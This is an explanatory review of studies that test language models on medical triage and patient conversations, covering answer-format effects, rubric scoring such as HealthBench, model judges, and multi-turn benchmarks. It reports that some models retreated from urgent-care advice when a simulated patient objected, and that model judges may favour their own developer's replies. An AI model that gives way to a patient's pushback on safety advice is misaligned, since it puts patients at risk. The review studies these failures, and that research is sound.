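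Gourabathina and colleagues made similar changes to 1,333 of the CRAFT-MD vignettes, most of which come from MedQA. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when models read the altered vignette and 7.6 points when they interviewed a simulated patient. These drops are practically the same, although the team argues that conversation makes the problem worse. The results suggest that even an exam score depends partly on spacing and capital letters.

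The models in this study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old. A small language model did much of the rewriting and read all the replies, so some of the apparent changes in advice may be that model's mistakes. Some alterations may also have changed the medical content. A patient who is "maybe" short of breath has described a slightly different problem from one who is short of breath, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently.

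*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares how 36 medical students and four models responded to altered cases. It reports that changes in gender and style affected the models more, while conversations and summaries that a language model had written from the case affected the students more.

The evidence for the first half of that finding is weaker than it looks. The team compared stability using mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that answers "no" to every case has a mutual information of zero, even though it never changes its answer. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their low values may partly reflect this uniformity. The students and models differed more clearly in how cautious they were, with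 the students recommending managing at home about 37 percentage points more often.

### Where the 51.6% figure comes from

Changes to the answer format have caused a larger dispute. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today, a British publication for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

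The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and another with findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 prompts, by changing the patient's race and gender, adding or omitting a remark that might sway the model's judgement, and adding or omitting an obstacle to getting care.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The prompt also required an explanation of at most 150 words and a confidence rating. Its instructions were to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if the model would normally ask questions first.

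Three physicians used clinical guidelines to help decide the correct level for each vignette. For half of the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels, and for 24 of those the accepted levels were C and D. Only four vignettes had D as the sole correct answer. Two describe an asthma attack, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, the condition in Hua and colleagues' vomiting case.

| Vignette | Responses below D |
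|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| All four | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

The asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient is a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, oxygen is low and carbon dioxide slightly raised, which Ramaswamy and colleagues read as a sign that the lungs may soon fail. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

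The 64 responses concern only two illnesses. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the variants made little difference to most results, so the study did not amount to 960 separate tests of the model. After the same reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses to these cases. Pooling them with the first 64 lowers the rate of under-triage from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because each depends heavily on which few illnesses the team chose.

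Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the product recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to develop. This fits their results, but two illnesses are a narrow basis for that conclusion. The product also recommended too much care in 64.8% of responses to the clear cases that patients could monitor at home, and in 95.3% when those vignettes gave only symptoms.

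Other results from the study support the idea that incidental details can change a model's behaviour. In cases with two acceptable levels, the swaying remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and in none when it also included test results. For another such patient, the message appeared in 7 of 16 responses without test results and in all 16 with them.

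Before publication, the reviewer suggested letting the model reply freely and sorting the replies into levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept requiring a letter answer because it made scoring reproducible and left less room for interpretation, but they acknowledged that it could hide more hedged advice. They also argued that their tidy vignettes gave the model the best possible conditions, so it would be unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages people actually send.

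### Free text and forced letters

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much results like these depend on the format. They used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region.

Their first study used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models received them both in the exam format and as ordinary patient messages with no restrictions on the reply. Average accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the patient messages. The team then kept the content of the asthma scenario the same and asked each model 25 times for either a letter or a free-text reply. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

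| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of these models appeared unable to recognise a dangerous asthma attack when they had to answer with a letter, but all three told the patient to seek emergency care when they could write in sentences. The difference is large, but it comes from 25 repetitions of one case. The letter format did not always cause failure. When the team shortened the case to a minimal patient message, each of the five models chose the emergency letter in all five attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 also chose it every time in the structured version, but never in a longer version written in a patient's voice.

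An earlier version of the paper contained only this first study and presented natural questions as a remedy for the models' failures. But the comparison had changed several things at once, including the instructions that came before the patient's message. The second, more careful study gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles, in four formats.

For two of the formats, a language model rewrote each vignette in words a patient might use, with instructions not to add or remove facts. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. In the table, accuracy is the share of responses within the range that Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted. The last column covers only the four emergency vignettes.

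| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, % | Emergencies under-triaged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4 | 20.8 |

Accuracy was noticeably lower only when the models answered the patient's wording in free text, the condition that should have scored highest if natural questions prevented the models' failures. The models scored highest when they answered the patient's wording but had to choose a letter, the same restriction that had produced the asthma failures in the first study. With the original wording, removing the answer format made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

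The differences in overall accuracy are modest. The largest, 5.7 points, is between answering the same patient messages in free text and with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that this difference was statistically significant, as were the two smaller ones between the patient-worded formats and the original prompt. But their test treated each pairing of a model with a case as separate evidence, although all six models saw the same 60 cases, so the results may look more certain than they are.

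Missing test results had a larger effect. In free text, the models were right on 84.7% of patient messages that included objective findings such as laboratory values and on 72.6% of those with only symptoms and history. People at home usually have no test results, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use.

The 50% in the table is close to the original 51.6% only by coincidence. With the exact original prompt, the six models under-triaged emergencies in only 8 of 48 responses, all in the asthma case without test results. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in the variant that the team reused. The high rate therefore did not carry over to other models under the same conditions, though this doesn't prove that it was wrong for ChatGPT Health.

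### How "get seen today" becomes an error

When a model replies in free text instead of choosing a letter, someone has to decide which letter the reply corresponds to. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges, and instructed them to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if the situation changed.

In the symptoms-only case of diabetic ketoacidosis, the models' free-text replies typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or they could not do the check. The scale has no level for "today" between C, which means within 24 to 48 hours, and D, which means the emergency department now. One judge rated only 3 of the 12 replies as D, and the other rated 6 as D. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose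 D all 12 times.

All the free-text replies that counted as under-triage in the four emergencies had received a C. The scoring did not distinguish advice to be seen within hours from advice that allowed a two-day wait. Across all 60 vignettes, the judges had to assign each free-text reply a single letter, even though about 60% of the replies made the need for urgent care depend on missing information, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% asked the patient at least one question.

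A physician on the team read 23 replies, weighted towards difficult ones, and rated 20 as safe. The physician also often disagreed with the benchmark's answer, including the D for the asthma attack. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between doctors about how urgent a case is, although we can't tell which doctors are right from one physician's opinion of a few replies.

The scoring may not explain all of the difference. The models wrote a new reply for each format, so their advice itself may have changed. A model that must choose between C and D may pick D because of the worst possible outcome, but hedge when it can write a paragraph. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate these explanations. A follow-up test could show a model its own free-text reply and ask which letter matches it.

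The hedged advice may also be less safe than answer D. It works only if the patient has a ketone test, uses it correctly and acts on the result. Some patients will do all this, but others will read "get seen today" and wait until the evening. A chatbot could follow up to check, but many people leave after the first reply.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the source of the format effect inside three small models that anyone can download. While a model processed a case, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whichever answer format followed. Just before the model answered, this information was harder to detect in two of the three models. The team suggests that the format affects how a model chooses its answer rather than how it processes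 the case.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because the information became about as hard to detect before a free-text reply as before a letter. When the team altered some of the internal activity linked to the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. The models' behaviour is easier to interpret. On patient-style messages, Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% with letters and 71.7% in free text, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 81.7% and 71.7%. Shuffling which letter stood for which level of care raised the smaller model's letter-format score to 69.8%, so most of its loss depended on how the original options were arranged.

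### Exam formats can mislead in either direction

Critics of testing models on medical exams usually worry that the exams overstate the models' ability, and some evidence supports this. Answer options can hint at the correct answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite an experiment in which models outscored physicians on multiple-choice questions about fictional medicine, where real medical knowledge could not have helped. GPT-4's accuracy on incomplete cases also fell sharply when Johri and colleagues removed the options.

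The asthma case shows that requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make its advice look worse than it is. The effect differs between models and between cases, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points from every exam score can't correct for it. On one asthma scenario, switching to free text raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25 correct answers out of 25, while Claude Opus 4.6 was already right every time.

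In the second study, the patient's wording with a forced letter scored higher than the original prompt, which undermines the argument that tidy vignettes show a model at its best. The format also seems unlikely to explain every bad triage result, since the symptoms-only asthma case from the original study produced mostly answers below D in all four formats. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these findings. Their answer to the journal's reviewer remains the best defence of the forced letter, and the disagreements between the model judges show that their concern about interpretation was reasonable.

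Small changes to the instructions can have large effects too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried a longer prompt that asked models to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon the patient needed to be seen, then choose one of four levels of care. When this prompt replaced the plain request for a letter, accuracy on the patient-style messages rose from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant but fell from 81.7% to 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered each case only once with the longer prompt, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a developer who tested only one prompt could easily pick the wrong model.

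Asking for a confidence rating, as the original prompt did, does little to reveal errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's confidence did not predict whether it was right after adjusting for case difficulty. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which also used four fixed levels, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 responses that under-triaged an emergency.

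Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing the same cases with both free-text and forced answers, and reporting how often the judges disagree. They think the most important missing experiment is one that lets the model ask questions and get answers the researchers wrote in advance. In the ketoacidosis case, the patient could then report a high ketone reading, and the judges could see whether the model changed "get seen today" to "go now".

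## Grading replies in whole conversations

The two model judges disagreed about the ketoacidosis replies partly because each had to reduce a paragraph of conditional advice to one of four letters. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, instead scores a reply against separate criteria in a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation.

TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on HealthBench. Its 5,000 conversations cover 49 languages and come with 48,562 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI generated some of the conversations with software, took others from sessions in which people tried to make models fail, and favoured difficult ones. The conversations are therefore not a sample of ordinary patients using a chatbot.

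### How a list of criteria becomes a score

Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, and criteria that describe bad advice carry negative points. A model judge decides whether the reply meets each one. The score for the conversation is then

score = points for all criteria met / points for all positive criteria.

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations and cannot be lower than zero. Here is an invented rubric for the person with stinging, cloudy urine, applied to two replies.

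| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about fever, back pain or vomiting | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Advises a urine test within a day or two | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks whether the person could be pregnant | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests taking leftover antibiotics | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 |

The positive criteria add up to 23, so both replies score 10/23, or 0.43. Reply B says little but is safe. Reply A asks a useful question but also advises the person to take a drug that a doctor chose for another illness, without knowing whether they are pregnant. A developer who saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer either reply.

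Scoring a reply by adding up the criteria it meets also favours long replies, because each extra point covered may earn marks and padding carries no penalty. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's follow-up benchmark, adjusts its scores for length.

Another weakness is that a rubric penalises only the mistakes that somebody expected. If a reply contains a made-up drug interaction, it loses no points unless one of the criteria covers it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) calls this a blind spot and investigates it by having one model insert errors into another model's replies before the judge grades them.

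### How well the judge agrees with physicians

HealthBench's judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. To check it, physicians graded 29,511 replies against 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Perfect agreement gives 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 at most. OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the same judge to grade Google's AI Overviews, got 0.707 on a sample of 3,000.

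That is well short of perfect, but physicians do not agree with each other much more. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, compares model judges with physicians on 52 of the English cases. The judges' agreement with the physicians ranged from 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.728. In a separate check on 78 cases, two physicians' scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average. That would be about five points on the rubric above, as much as the question about pregnancy is worth.

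Random disagreements of this kind largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, unlike consistent leniency or strictness. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models but still be unreliable in deciding whether a particular reply is safe.

The physicians' check also covers only part of the judge's grading. According to *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 14% of HealthBench criteria apply to more than one conversation. Physicians wrote each of the others for a single conversation, and the 0.709 figure doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 grades those.

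Some newer benchmarks report closer agreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared its judge with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical cases and got a macro-F1 of 0.844 with one group and 0.808 with the other. On *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses Chinese online consultations, three model judges gave average scores within 3% of each other and agreed with a physician panel about as well as they agreed among themselves. These benchmarks use different criteria, and *MedRealMM* uses a different measure of agreement, so the figures don't show that its judges are better than GPT-4.1. They suggest that researchers have to establish a model judge's reliability separately for each benchmark.

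A judge may also favour replies from its own developer's models because they resemble the replies it would write. When the judge and the model under test share a developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports how the model ranks under a second judge.

### HealthBench scores, and what they are scores of

In figures OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models in 2025, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and o3 scored 59.8%. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 scored 31.6%. On the consensus criteria alone, all seven models in the comparison scored between 82.6% and 92.8%. The same model can therefore score very high or very low, depending on which conversations and criteria are included.

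Average scores also hide variation between replies to the same conversation. A patient usually sees only one reply, and TechRound reports that the worst of 16 could score up to a third below the average.

HealthBench Professional appeared in April 2026. It has 525 cases, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who wrote the replies | Score |
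|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

These scores are not percentages of correct advice, so the physicians' 43.7 does not mean that more than half of what they wrote, with all the time they wanted, was wrong. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and the rubrics list more than most doctors would think to put in a message. GPT-5.4 was the judge, so it graded its own replies in the two highest-scoring rows.

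For studying patients, the bigger limitation of HealthBench Professional is that its users are clinicians. The original HealthBench remains more relevant, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still included a section on it in September. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark for conversations about mental health, which OpenAI released the same month and built with more than 80 licensed experts.

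OpenAI has also had physicians judge replies directly. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), it reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model at the time, above those from older models and those written by other physicians. The panel also found that the model failed to ask for needed context less often than the physicians who wrote replies. This is encouraging because patients leave out so much, although OpenAI was testing its own product. We can also learn less from it about how doctors work in a clinic, where they routinely ask questions, because these physicians were writing replies that nobody would answer.

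HealthBench also tests only a single reply. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the model's task, which is "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message." Many of the conversations have several turns, but the earlier replies are part of the prepared text. The model under test did not write them, so it cannot have steered the conversation badly. It can earn points for asking about fever, but no patient then answers. HealthBench is still a much better test of a single reply than MedQA, because it rewards good questions and clear warnings as well as a correct diagnosis.

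### Live conversations with a simulated patient

In PatientAgentBench, which Amazon's health AI team built, a simulated patient writes the first message, the model replies, and the exchange continues until the patient is satisfied or 15 turns have passed. The model can also use 15 software tools to act for the patient, for example by booking appointments or requesting refills.

The model has the patient's record, including medicines, but only the simulated patient has the reason for the message. The model therefore has to ask questions to find out what is wrong. The simulated patient also has a personality, which may be cooperative, anxious, terse, stoic, sceptical or confused.

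Vatanparvar and colleagues ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios, producing 12,000 conversations. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Unlike HealthBench, the study uses the same 102 criteria for every conversation, so new scenarios don't need new rubrics. An average score of 3 or more counts as a pass. The table shows the pass rate for three of the six qualities.

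| Model | Task completion | Clinical safety | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 98 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 98 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 91 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 94 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 91 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 80 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93 | 56 | 32 |

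Nearly every model did what the patient asked. They differed most on triage, which here means asking enough questions, assessing the problem and recommending a suitable level of care. Even weak models usually escalated obvious emergencies. The difficult cases were routine requests from people with complicated health problems. In one kind of case, a patient whose record shows several medicines, worsening symptoms and suicidal thoughts asks only to change pharmacy. A careful nurse would ask how the patient was doing, but the models often just updated the pharmacy.

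An exam question could not reveal this failure, because it is always clear that there is a medical problem to solve. HealthBench might reveal it if someone wrote a suitable criterion, but it could not show what happens when the patient resists. Some of the weakest models correctly recommended urgent care, then backed down when the patient objected. Triage scores also fell when patients were sceptical, stoic or terse. GPT-5.5's average score differed by 0.79 points between the patient personality types it handled best and worst, the largest gap of any model.

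The problem seems at least partly fixable. Pass rates rose to nearly 99% on all six qualities when the team wrote clinical screening and safety rules into the instructions around one model, without changing the model itself. Hua and colleagues' short instruction had a weaker effect on which questions models asked, although their test was far smaller.

The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also ranked first and second, with overall scores of 4.25 and 4.22. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.20. The team hid the models' names, but a slight preference for familiar phrasing could still determine the order of the top three. It could hardly explain the gap between them and Qwen3-Next-80B, which scored 3.10.

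To check the judges' scores, eight clinicians scored 75 of the conversations. The clinicians' average was within one point of the judges' score in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality being scored, while pairs of clinicians were within one point of each other in 63% to 93%. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale. On average, the judges scored clinical safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians did, and triage 0.52 points lower. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider strictness desirable in a safety test, and it may not change the ranking of the models. But with the pass mark at 3, a difference of nearly a point could turn many passes into failures, so the pass rates are less trustworthy than the ranking.

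The patients are also invented. Another language model wrote their records and stories, and two-thirds of the scenarios are complicated by design.

### Patients' follow-up questions on Reddit

Munnangi and Savage built their benchmark, ThReadMed-QA, from real patients' posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where moderators verify which contributors are medical professionals. They kept threads in which the original poster asked at least two follow-up questions and a physician answered every one. This left 2,437 threads with 8,204 questions, from 2015 to 2023.

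Munnangi and Savage tested five models on 238 of the threads, containing 948 questions. Each model replied to the patient's first message, then to the patient's next message, and so on. GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's and awarded a full point, half a point or nothing.

GPT-5 did best, with 41.2% of its replies fully correct, 47.5% partially correct and 11.3% wrong. The 41.2% covers all turns, although the paper's discussion section at one point gives it as the figure for the first turn. A reply could lose half a point for one missing warning, so replies that were not fully correct did not necessarily mislead patients. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, got 6.2% fully correct.

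All five models scored lower on the third turn than on the first. The table's last column shows scores from a control in which physicians' replies replaced the model's earlier ones. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | First turn | Third turn | Third turn, after physicians' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
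| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

The decline mostly stops there. GPT-5's average for the fourth to sixth turns was 61.4, slightly above its score on the third.

#### Consistency within a conversation

An average can hide a model that gives one excellent reply and one terrible one to the same patient. Munnangi and Savage therefore take the difference between the best and worst reply in each conversation, average it over all conversations, and subtract the result from 1:

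consistency = 1 − average of (highest score − lowest score).

If one conversation has scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.5 throughout, the differences are 1 and 0, and the consistency is 0.5. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama had the highest consistency (63.9) because its replies were consistently mediocre. Claude Haiku had the lowest (45.2), and 27.7% of its conversations contained both a fully correct and a completely wrong reply, compared with 16.8% for GPT-5.

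A patient cannot tell which of those replies to trust, so the measure matters. It should not be used alone, since a model that was always wrong would score 100. It also tends to fall as conversations get longer, because each extra reply can widen the range but never narrow it.

#### Do errors lead to more errors?

The second measure, called the error propagation rate, is the chance that a wrong reply follows another wrong reply:

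error propagation rate = P(next reply wrong | this reply wrong).

GPT-5's error rate was 38.6% after a reply containing a mistake, compared with 6.3% after a fully correct reply, a ratio of 6.1. The ratios for the other models ranged from 1.9 to 4.2. Munnangi and Savage describe this as a cascade, in which one mistake leads to more in later replies.

The same pattern can appear without contamination, because some threads are harder than others. A hypothetical model might get half its replies wrong in a difficult fifth of threads and 2% wrong in the rest, with no reply affecting the next. About 12% of its replies would be wrong overall. The chance of a wrong reply would be 43% after a wrong one and 7% after any other, a ratio of nearly 6. These invented numbers come close to GPT-5's results, so a high ratio is weak evidence that errors spread.

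Replacing a model's earlier replies with a physician's is a better test, because it should help if the model's own mistakes caused the decline. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did significantly worse with the physician's replies. Claude Haiku improved by about 3.5 points on the third turn, which suggests that its earlier mistakes had done some harm, and Gemini's improvement was not statistically significant. For most of the models, then, the decline does not seem to come mainly from their own earlier errors.

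Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are harder than first questions. They calculate the share of the decline that difficulty explains by dividing the drop in the control by the ordinary drop. For GPT-5 this gives (75.2 − 50.0) / (75.2 − 59.0) = 156%. A share above 100% is a sign that the calculation includes more than difficulty. It counts all of the decline that the physicians' replies failed to fix.

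Reply length may be one factor. Physicians' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. According to Munnangi and Savage, removing a model's own long answer does harm because the model then has less to build on. A model might also copy the physicians' brevity and leave out warnings that the judge checks for.

The judge may also be responsible for part of the decline. Its prompt contained the patient's current message, the physician's answer and the model's answer, but none of the earlier conversation. Some follow-ups are no more than "That makes sense", and a reply to that is hard to grade out of context. If a model gave a warning in its first reply and did not repeat it in the third, nothing in the judge's prompt would show that the patient had already received it. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the judge the whole thread, or by rewriting each follow-up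 as a complete question and testing it on its own.

#### Whose threads, and whose answers

The selection of threads also skews the benchmark towards confusing, worrying or complicated problems, because people who got a clear answer to their first question had little reason to ask two more. Most chatbot conversations in the logs end before a third question, and the test set deliberately includes a larger share of long threads than the full collection. The results are useful for understanding patients who keep asking, who may need help most, but they don't show how a typical conversation goes.

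The correct answer to each question is one physician's reply, written for a forum without examining the patient. Another physician might have given different advice or added a warning. Munnangi and Savage did not have a second physician answer the questions, so nobody knows how a human would score under the same rules. For 47.4% of the questions, no model gave a fully correct reply. Some of these failures may reflect real gaps in all five models, while others may have occurred because the physician made a point that few colleagues would consider essential. Munnangi and Savage also did not check GPT-4o's grades against physicians' grades, which they leave to future work.

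A high exam score still doesn't guarantee good answers to patients. But the discussion section's comparison of 90% on MedQA with 41% on Reddit threads exaggerates the difference, because a Reddit reply has to get several separate things right, while an exam answer only needs the right letter.

### Grading what ChatGPT told its users

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to grade the replies in their 15,555 donated health conversations, in which people had used ChatGPT for their own purposes. The model read up to five recent exchanges at a time and gave the latest reply a safety score from 1 to 7, based on how likely the reply was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

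The share of high-risk conversations was 20.6% in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The most common score in every country was 7, the safest. Grading a conversation by its worst reply is reasonable, since one dangerous instruction can be enough to cause harm, but it gives long conversations more chances to fail.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. Between 33% and 48% of conversations about symptoms or managing a condition were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 128 of the high-risk conversations. ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of them, and in 56 it failed to refer the person to a professional or played down the problem. Some conversations had both faults.

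They then graded some of the replies again with more information about the user. A language model read each person's earlier conversations and listed lasting facts relevant to their health, such as chronic illnesses, medicines and state of mind. The judge used this profile to decide whether the reply was safe for that person. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who has mentioned an eating disorder.

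Only 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, had a history that revealed anything useful.

| Country | High-risk without profile, % | High-risk with profile, % |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3 | 44.4 |
| Brazil | 26.1 | 42.7 |
| Nigeria | 38.3 | 51.8 |
| Pakistan | 36.5 | 51.1 |

The increase was between 13 and 17 percentage points in every country. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed acceptable became high-risk once the judge had the profile. The increase was largest for fitness advice, at 26 to 30 points from a low starting point. A fixed rubric for a diet question would probably miss these cases, because whoever wrote it would have had an average adult in mind.

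These conversations were already riskier than the full collection before the judge saw any profile, so the higher percentages should not be applied to all health conversations. The second prompt may also have made the judge stricter by drawing its attention to the person's vulnerabilities. Grading the same replies with a stranger's profile would show how much of the increase comes from the facts about the user and how much from the prompt. Even when a user had mentioned an illness months earlier, ChatGPT may not have had access to that conversation when it replied.

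A model judge did all the scoring, and the researchers observed no harm. Nobody knows whether the users followed the advice, ignored it or saw a doctor anyway. One of the researchers found a concrete fault in each of the 128 high-risk conversations, which suggests the judge was not flagging them at random. But that researcher knew the judge's verdict and was not described as a clinician. The check also could not reveal dangerous replies that the judge had passed.

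The high-risk share rose with successive ChatGPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. People may have asked newer models harder questions, so the rise doesn't prove that the models got worse. OpenAI reports that the rate of health replies with a possible factual error fell by 71% over two months in 2026. However, its measure covers newer models and concerns factual accuracy, and an accurate reply can still be unsafe if it ignores the person's illness.

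### Physicians and lay readers

Vatanparvar and colleagues also cite a review by Draelos and colleagues (2026), in which physicians read consumer chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians judged some of the answers unsafe, so the concern does not rest only on one model's grading of another.

Patients may not notice such problems. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected replies from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 posts from r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 replies without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay raters gave all three models similarly favourable ratings.

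If patients react in the same way, thumbs-up ratings and satisfaction surveys will not show which chatbot gives safer advice. However, the physicians rated medical qualities, while the lay raters judged whether a reply was easy to understand, trustworthy and possible to act on. Three replies could well be equally clear but differ in accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues also limited Claude's replies to 300 tokens, which may have lowered its marks for completeness. The lay raters averaged about 25 years old and were reading about strangers' problems.

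Lay raters judged how easy ChatGPT's replies were to understand, which the physicians' ratings did not measure. They tended to find a reply harder to understand the more accurate and complete the physicians judged it to be. A rubric that adds points for each further warning or possible diagnosis could therefore push developers towards replies that satisfy physicians but confuse patients.

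## Trials with members of the public on written cases

The lay raters in Afolabi and colleagues' study read replies that chatbots had written to other people, and did not have to make any decision afterwards. A trial can test more of how people seek and use medical information by giving participants a written medical case, letting them discuss it with a chatbot, and then checking what they would do.

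Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each person worked through up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Another, according to the University of Oxford, is about a new mother who is exhausted and constantly out of breath. Every scenario also describes the person's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what mattered.

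Participants then chose the disposition, which is the level of care the person needs, from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They were also asked to name every medical condition they considered relevant to their choice.

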